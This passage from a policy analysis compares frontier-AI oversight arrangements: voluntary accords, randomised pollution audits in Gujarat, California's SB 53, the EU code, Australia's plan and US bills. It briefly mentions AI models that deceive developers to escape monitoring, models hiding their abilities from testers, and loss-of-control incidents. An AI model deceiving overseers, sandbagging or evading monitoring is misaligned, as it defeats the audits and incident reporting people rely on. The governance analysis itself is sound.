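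Standards bodies are usually legal as long as their members do not use them to shut out rivals. In 1980, makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring packed a meeting of an American fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. The code influenced building rules across the country. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a plastic conduit maker could sue over the vote. An AI authority could face similar accusations if it certified only expensive tests that the leading labs already ran. It could reduce this risk by giving smaller developers and outside experts real votes.

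### What each arrangement leaves open

Two other agreements have more signatories from outside the United States but require less. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). In early December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which came out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with British-American relations, drafted them. The companies promised to build models that are "safe,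 honest and transparent by design" and to keep people in control, but LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. An auditor would have trouble testing a model against the principles, because they state aims and let the companies decide how to meet them.

The more specific arrangements differ mainly in who does the checking:

| | Anthropic's embedded evaluators | White House accord | Standards authority, as planned | Paris Call |
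|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the standard? | Anthropic | Each company, until they agree on joint standards | The authority | Nobody, since it sets no common limits |
| Who chooses the checker? | Anthropic | Each company hires its own auditor | The authority would certify auditors | Not settled |
| What do outsiders learn? | Evaluators are supposed to report incidents | Each company's plan for technical controls | Not settled | Signatories share alerts about serious incidents |
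| What does a breach cost? | Reputation | Reputation, and perhaps the White House's favour | Not settled | Reputation |
| Who is outside? | Every other company | Microsoft, Amazon and all foreign developers | Everyone but its three founders, so far | The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta |

Under the accord, each company hires and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. The companies could instead pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors. They could do this without a new law, so it would be an easy way to show that they wanted strict audits.

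Chinese developers have joined none of these arrangements, so American companies could lose their lead if they slowed down for long. Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips while it seeks an agreement with China on safety. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small step that he welcomed in his second essay. The hotline may help contain an accident, but neither government can use it to check how fast the other's companies are training new models.

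### Is a voluntary start worth having?

Tom Wheeler chaired the US communications regulator under President Obama and had earlier run two industry lobbying groups. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could pass an audit by narrowing what the auditor checks, for example by including how it monitors customers' use of a model but leaving out the more powerful models that its own researchers use.

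Wheeler's more basic objection is that institutions that answer to the public should write the rules. He writes in *The empty national AI policy framework* that "Power does not regulate itself." Even a strict private standard would not satisfy this objection, because the public could not vote out the people who wrote it. Wheeler is arguing against the apparent interests of Google, Amazon and Meta, which donate to his publisher, the Brookings Institution.

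He doesn't want to exclude the companies, however. When they offered at the G7 summit to help governments set standards, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting if governments and civil society joined the process and someone could enforce the results. In 2024, Wheeler and Blair Levin had similarly called for a supervised process for developing standards, continuing compliance checks, and a market that rewards companies for exceeding the standards, Brookings reported. They also wanted regulators to encourage cooperation on safety without letting it become an anticompetitive alliance.

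Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, is more hopeful and calls the accord "in many ways a positive step", but thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. A voluntary standard has some advantages while nobody knows which safety measures work. Companies can change it within weeks, whereas Congress may take years to correct a law, so a mistake in the standard does less damage.

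That argument is stronger for the methods of an audit than for the duty to have one. Nobody yet knows the best way to test whether a model is hiding its abilities, so it makes sense to let auditors experiment. But companies don't need to experiment to decide whether an auditor should be free to report a failed test. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) takes a position between Wheeler's and Londono's, arguing that the accord can work if binding enforcement or federal oversight supports it.

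The accord's first audits will give both sides some evidence. If an auditor finds a serious fault and the company delays a profitable model to fix it, Londono will have a good example of self-regulation working without a penalty. If the companies disclose only that they have hired auditors, the public will know little more about their models than before the accord.

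## How can governments use company knowledge without handing over the decision?

Each company that signed the White House accord chooses and pays its own auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also chose and paid their own auditors until the state's pollution regulator let researchers test an alternative. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year experiment, in which factories still had to let auditors in, but some could no longer choose the auditor.

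### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, Gujarat required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a certificate renewed every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose the certificate for filing a false report.

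Nobody trusted the auditors' reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors probably never took all the measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the true figure was 59%, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

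- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without announcing their visits.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

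Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% fall. But the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because plants responded to honest audits when they expected a bad result to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity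 in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was only slightly too high.

Gujarat adopted the reforms statewide in 2015. Plants pay for their own audits but can't choose the auditor or negotiate the fee, because software now assigns auditors at random and the price is fixed.

### Would this work for AI audits?

A pollution auditor measures known chemicals with standard equipment and compares the results with legal limits. Someone else can repeat the measurement ten days later and should get a similar result. AI audits depend more on judgement, so two honest auditors can reach different conclusions. A second team could rerun a sample of the tests and catch an auditor who had skipped or misreported some, but it would struggle to show that the auditor had chosen the wrong tests. Paying auditors a bonus when their results agree could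 do harm, because their safest choice would be to use the same easy tests as everyone else.

AI also has far fewer companies and auditors than Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only three organisations can audit a frontier model, each will soon audit the same company again, whoever makes the assignments. Random assignment would then matter less than preventing a company from dismissing its auditor or withholding the fee. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need time to learn a client's affairs. Longer assignments would suit AI, since an auditor may need months to understand how a company trains and monitors its models.

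The researchers introduced three of the changes together, so they could not measure each one's effect. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. An AI scheme that copied only the central fund might achieve less. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and that auditors and the people checking them might start colluding over a longer period.

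The failure of the old system is probably a better guide to AI than the size of the improvement. Certificates, time limits and the threat of losing a licence did not keep auditors honest while the plants were hiring them. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001, had earned more from advising Enron than from auditing it. Congress responded by creating a body to oversee auditors, but it did not make companies change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the SEC had recommended this.

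Drug regulation in the United States also separates supplying evidence from judging it. A drug company designs and pays for the trials of its own drug because it knows the drug best. It then gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the data on individual patients, and FDA scientists do their own analysis before the agency decides whether to allow the drug's sale. The company also pays a fee towards the review, but it can't take its application to a more lenient agency.

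### California: the company writes the plan

Among the main laws and bills on frontier AI, California's SB 53 leaves the most to the companies. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes its approach as starting with transparency and building up evidence for later regulation. A large frontier developer has to do five main things:

- **Publish a safety framework and follow it.** The framework must explain how the company identifies catastrophic risks, which safeguards it uses and how it protects its model weights. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
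- **Publish a report with each new frontier model**, including a summary of its risk assessments and of any part that outside evaluators played.
- **Report critical safety incidents** to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, the company has 24 hours to tell the authorities.
- **Send the same office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally**, normally every three months.
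- **Protect employees who report a catastrophic danger**, and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The protection covers staff whose work involves managing the risk of critical incidents, so it may miss an engineer elsewhere who happens to notice something.

The company still chooses its own thresholds, runs its own tests and decides whether to release the model. The state can act if the company breaks its own rules or makes a seriously misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to break. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on wording that OpenAI had written.

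The duty to report incidents has a large gap. A company has to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face caused neither, so OpenAI could have argued that this part of the law did not apply. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a federal draft from June 2026 did not require actual harm, but also left out deception. A better definition would include deception and not require actual harm, so that regulators can learn from incidents before anyone is hurt. The wording can also decide whether a law passes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that disagreements over definitions and scope have often been significant obstacles to legislation.

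Ziosi and colleagues report that California's law has nonetheless inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. They defend it as a way to produce evidence while nobody knows which rules work, but they think California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A company's published test results help outsiders only if someone has the access and skill to check them.

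### Europe: a code backed by law

The EU gives companies a similar part in writing the rules, but its regulator has more power to disagree with them. Independent experts drafted the code of practice for general-purpose AI with comments from about 1,000 participants, including the companies. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act apply whether or not a company signs. Following the code is one way for a company to show that it meets those duties.

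Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Under that chapter, companies must examine four risks from their most powerful models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each company proposes how much risk is acceptable and must justify its answer to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. It must normally also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed or it cannot find anyone qualified.

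The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter revenue rate. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so companies cannot yet know how readily it will use them.

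Companies may also disagree with the Commission about what they must tell it. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds it unclear what this duty covers. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a site that distributes software, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about the breach of the Australian health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this. If so, the Commission could fix much of the problem by publishing a plain list of the incidents it wants reported.

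### Australia: a response to the Medicare breach

Australia's government heard about the breach of its health portal three months late. On 10 November 2026, it announced that it would legally require frontier developers to meet six duties (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*). Developers will have to keep security controls, manage serious risks, submit models to independent evaluation, report significant incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and update their practices as standards change.

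A new AI safety regulator will enforce these duties. The government expects to introduce the bill in early 2027 and has not yet set the penalties. It has also raised the possibility of a criminal offence for AI companies that fail to prevent harm. Calling the evaluators "independent" will mean little until the bill specifies who appoints and pays them. Parliament could settle both points by letting the regulator appoint the evaluators and charging developers a fixed fee to pay them.

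### Three bills in Congress

In September 2026 a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the US Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. By early December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would do at least part of this. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

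The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that check companies for the government. It grew out of a 269-page draft from June, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version.

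Under the June draft, large developers "must retain" a licensed verifier, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If that means a company can choose its own from a list, the verifiers will be in much the same position as Gujarat's old auditors, who also held licences. The regulator could avoid this by assigning the verifiers itself. Verifiers would, however, report to the government at least twice a year, and if one found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

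Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, also uses independent verifiers, but requires companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, leaves the least up to the companies. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against other people. The regulator could also limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which would let it ban fully automated AI research. Anthropic's embedded evaluators do similar work, but Anthropic can end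 their arrangement.

| Law or proposal | Who sets the standard? | Who tests, and who pays? | Who can block a release? | What can a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Each company | The company, at its own expense | Only the company | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and code | The Act and the code, though companies propose how much risk is acceptable | The company and evaluators it hires; the Commission can also test | The Commission, though companies do not need its approval beforehand | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher |
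| Australia's plan | The government | Independent evaluators; payment not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| FRONTIER | No binding federal standard | Independent verifiers, retained by the company in the June draft | The government, through a court in the June draft | Up to $1 million per violation per day in the July version |
| MONITOR | The government | Independent verifiers | The government, by refusing approval | An unapproved model stays off the market |
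| SAFE AI | The government | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | A blocked release, and liability for harm to others |

The designs also differ in what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose that after six weeks of testing, evaluators can only estimate that the chance of a model helping someone cause an epidemic is between 0.01% and 1%. In California, the company decides whether to release it. Under the June federal draft, an attorney general would have to persuade a judge to stop the release, so the model would probably be released. Under a licensing law, the company would have to persuade the regulator to allow the release, so the model would probably be held back. Tests of frontier models are often inconclusive, so who must prove the case may matter more than the exact safety standard.

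Fines are a weaker tool than the power to block a release. In the earlier two-firm example, a firm would wait only if the expected penalty for shipping exceeded $1.5 billion. The July version of FRONTIER allowed fines of $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). At that rate, releasing a model three months early in breach of one rule would cost at most about $90 million. An EU fine on the largest companies could be large enough to make them wait, but only if they were fairly sure of getting caught. A regulator that can block a release does not need to guess the right fine, because the company earns nothing from the model until it complies.

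### Can governments find the expertise?

A government that makes the decision has to understand the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a required check before release binds companies only as far as the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with them. An understaffed agency would either approve models it had barely examined or delay safe ones.

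Private verifiers can solve this problem, according to their supporters. The Washington Examiner piece argues that the government can't just run the tests itself, because the necessary tests don't exist yet. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verifiers, who wants a competitive market of them because he says AI changes faster than any law.

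But competition improves a product in the ways its buyers want. A company about to launch a model would like a quick test that the model will pass, while a regulator has more reason to want a hard one. The government could keep the competition and become the buyer by hiring private verifiers and assigning them to companies. This would also let it use specialists who wouldn't take a civil service job.

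A market of verifiers would take time to build. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government do the checking first and gradually hand it to approved private bodies, while keeping the authority to act. The Institute for Security and Technology says that with only about five frontier labs, government testing might be faster and more independent than private testing.

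A small fee on developers could pay for the testing. A fee of 0.1% of revenue would raise about $68 million a year from Anthropic at its third-quarter rate, nearly seven times the budget of the American government's testing centre. If Congress set the fee in law, the company could not reduce it after an unfavourable report.

### Secrets and delay

Every additional person with access to an unreleased model might leak something about it. A rival would pay well for a company's training methods, and a foreign intelligence service would want the weights. Evaluators can reduce this risk by testing the model on the company's own computers instead of taking a copy. American law already makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation. Private verifiers may need stricter rules, because the same verifier might examine competitors such as OpenAI and Google.

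Companies can also use secrecy as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. SB 53 and the July version of FRONTIER both let companies remove trade secrets from the reports they publish. This is reasonable if the regulator can read the full version, since the public does not need instructions for making a dangerous model. California requires companies to keep the unredacted material for five years. A regulator could check a random sample of the redactions each year to see whether they cover real trade secrets.

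Delay is harder to avoid. If a review took three months, a company that releases a model every few weeks would always have several waiting. Evaluators who already worked inside the company could start testing during training, and small updates could get a shorter check. A law could also set a deadline for the regulator's decision.

Deadlines also carry risks. In 1992, the FDA accepted target dates for reviewing drugs in return for industry fees. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before these deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Reviewers short of time may approve something they would otherwise have questioned. An AI regulator that missed its deadline should have to explain why in public, but the model under review shouldn't get automatic approval.

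The laws may also take effect too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, companies would not have to follow those parts until December 2028. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but without the evaluators and standards that the rest of the law provides. Congress could set earlier deadlines for duties that need little preparation, such as reporting incidents and giving evaluators access, and leave more time for technical standards.

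### Who controls the regulator?

A new regulator could end up serving the companies it oversees. Evaluators who share an office with a company's engineers may come to see problems as the engineers do, or hope to work for the company. Bank regulators have long stationed supervisors inside the largest banks. A review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned after the 2008 financial crisis found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks.

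Regulators can move evaluators to a different company every two or three years, though the evaluators would lose some of what they have learned with each move. Regulators can also copy Gujarat's surprise checks and have a separate team repeat part of the evaluators' work. If state laws stay in force, a company that has captured the federal regulator would still have to deal with California. The damage from capture depends on the regulator's powers. A captured agency that only collects reports might overlook a danger, but one that issues licences could also keep a leading company's competitors off the market.

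Politicians could misuse a licensing agency as well. President Trump has already punished Anthropic by banning federal agencies from using its models. If Anthropic had needed a licence for each new model, he could have threatened its whole business. A president could also approve a dangerous model made by a political ally. The SAFE AI Act gives the power to block releases to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss. Officials with fixed terms might be more independent, but President Trump dismissed two Federal Trade Commission members in 2025 before their terms ended.

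The June federal draft avoided some of this danger by leaving the decision to a judge, but this also made dangerous models harder to stop. A licensing law could provide some of the same protection by listing the safety grounds for refusing a licence and letting companies appeal quickly to a court. Americans for Responsible Innovation asks for a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for restricting a model. The evaluators' report should be part of that procedure, so that a company could show it to the court if the secretary refused approval even though the evaluators had found no serious danger. If the secretary approved a model in which they had found a serious danger, Congress and the public should be able to read their conclusions, with only the sensitive technical details removed.
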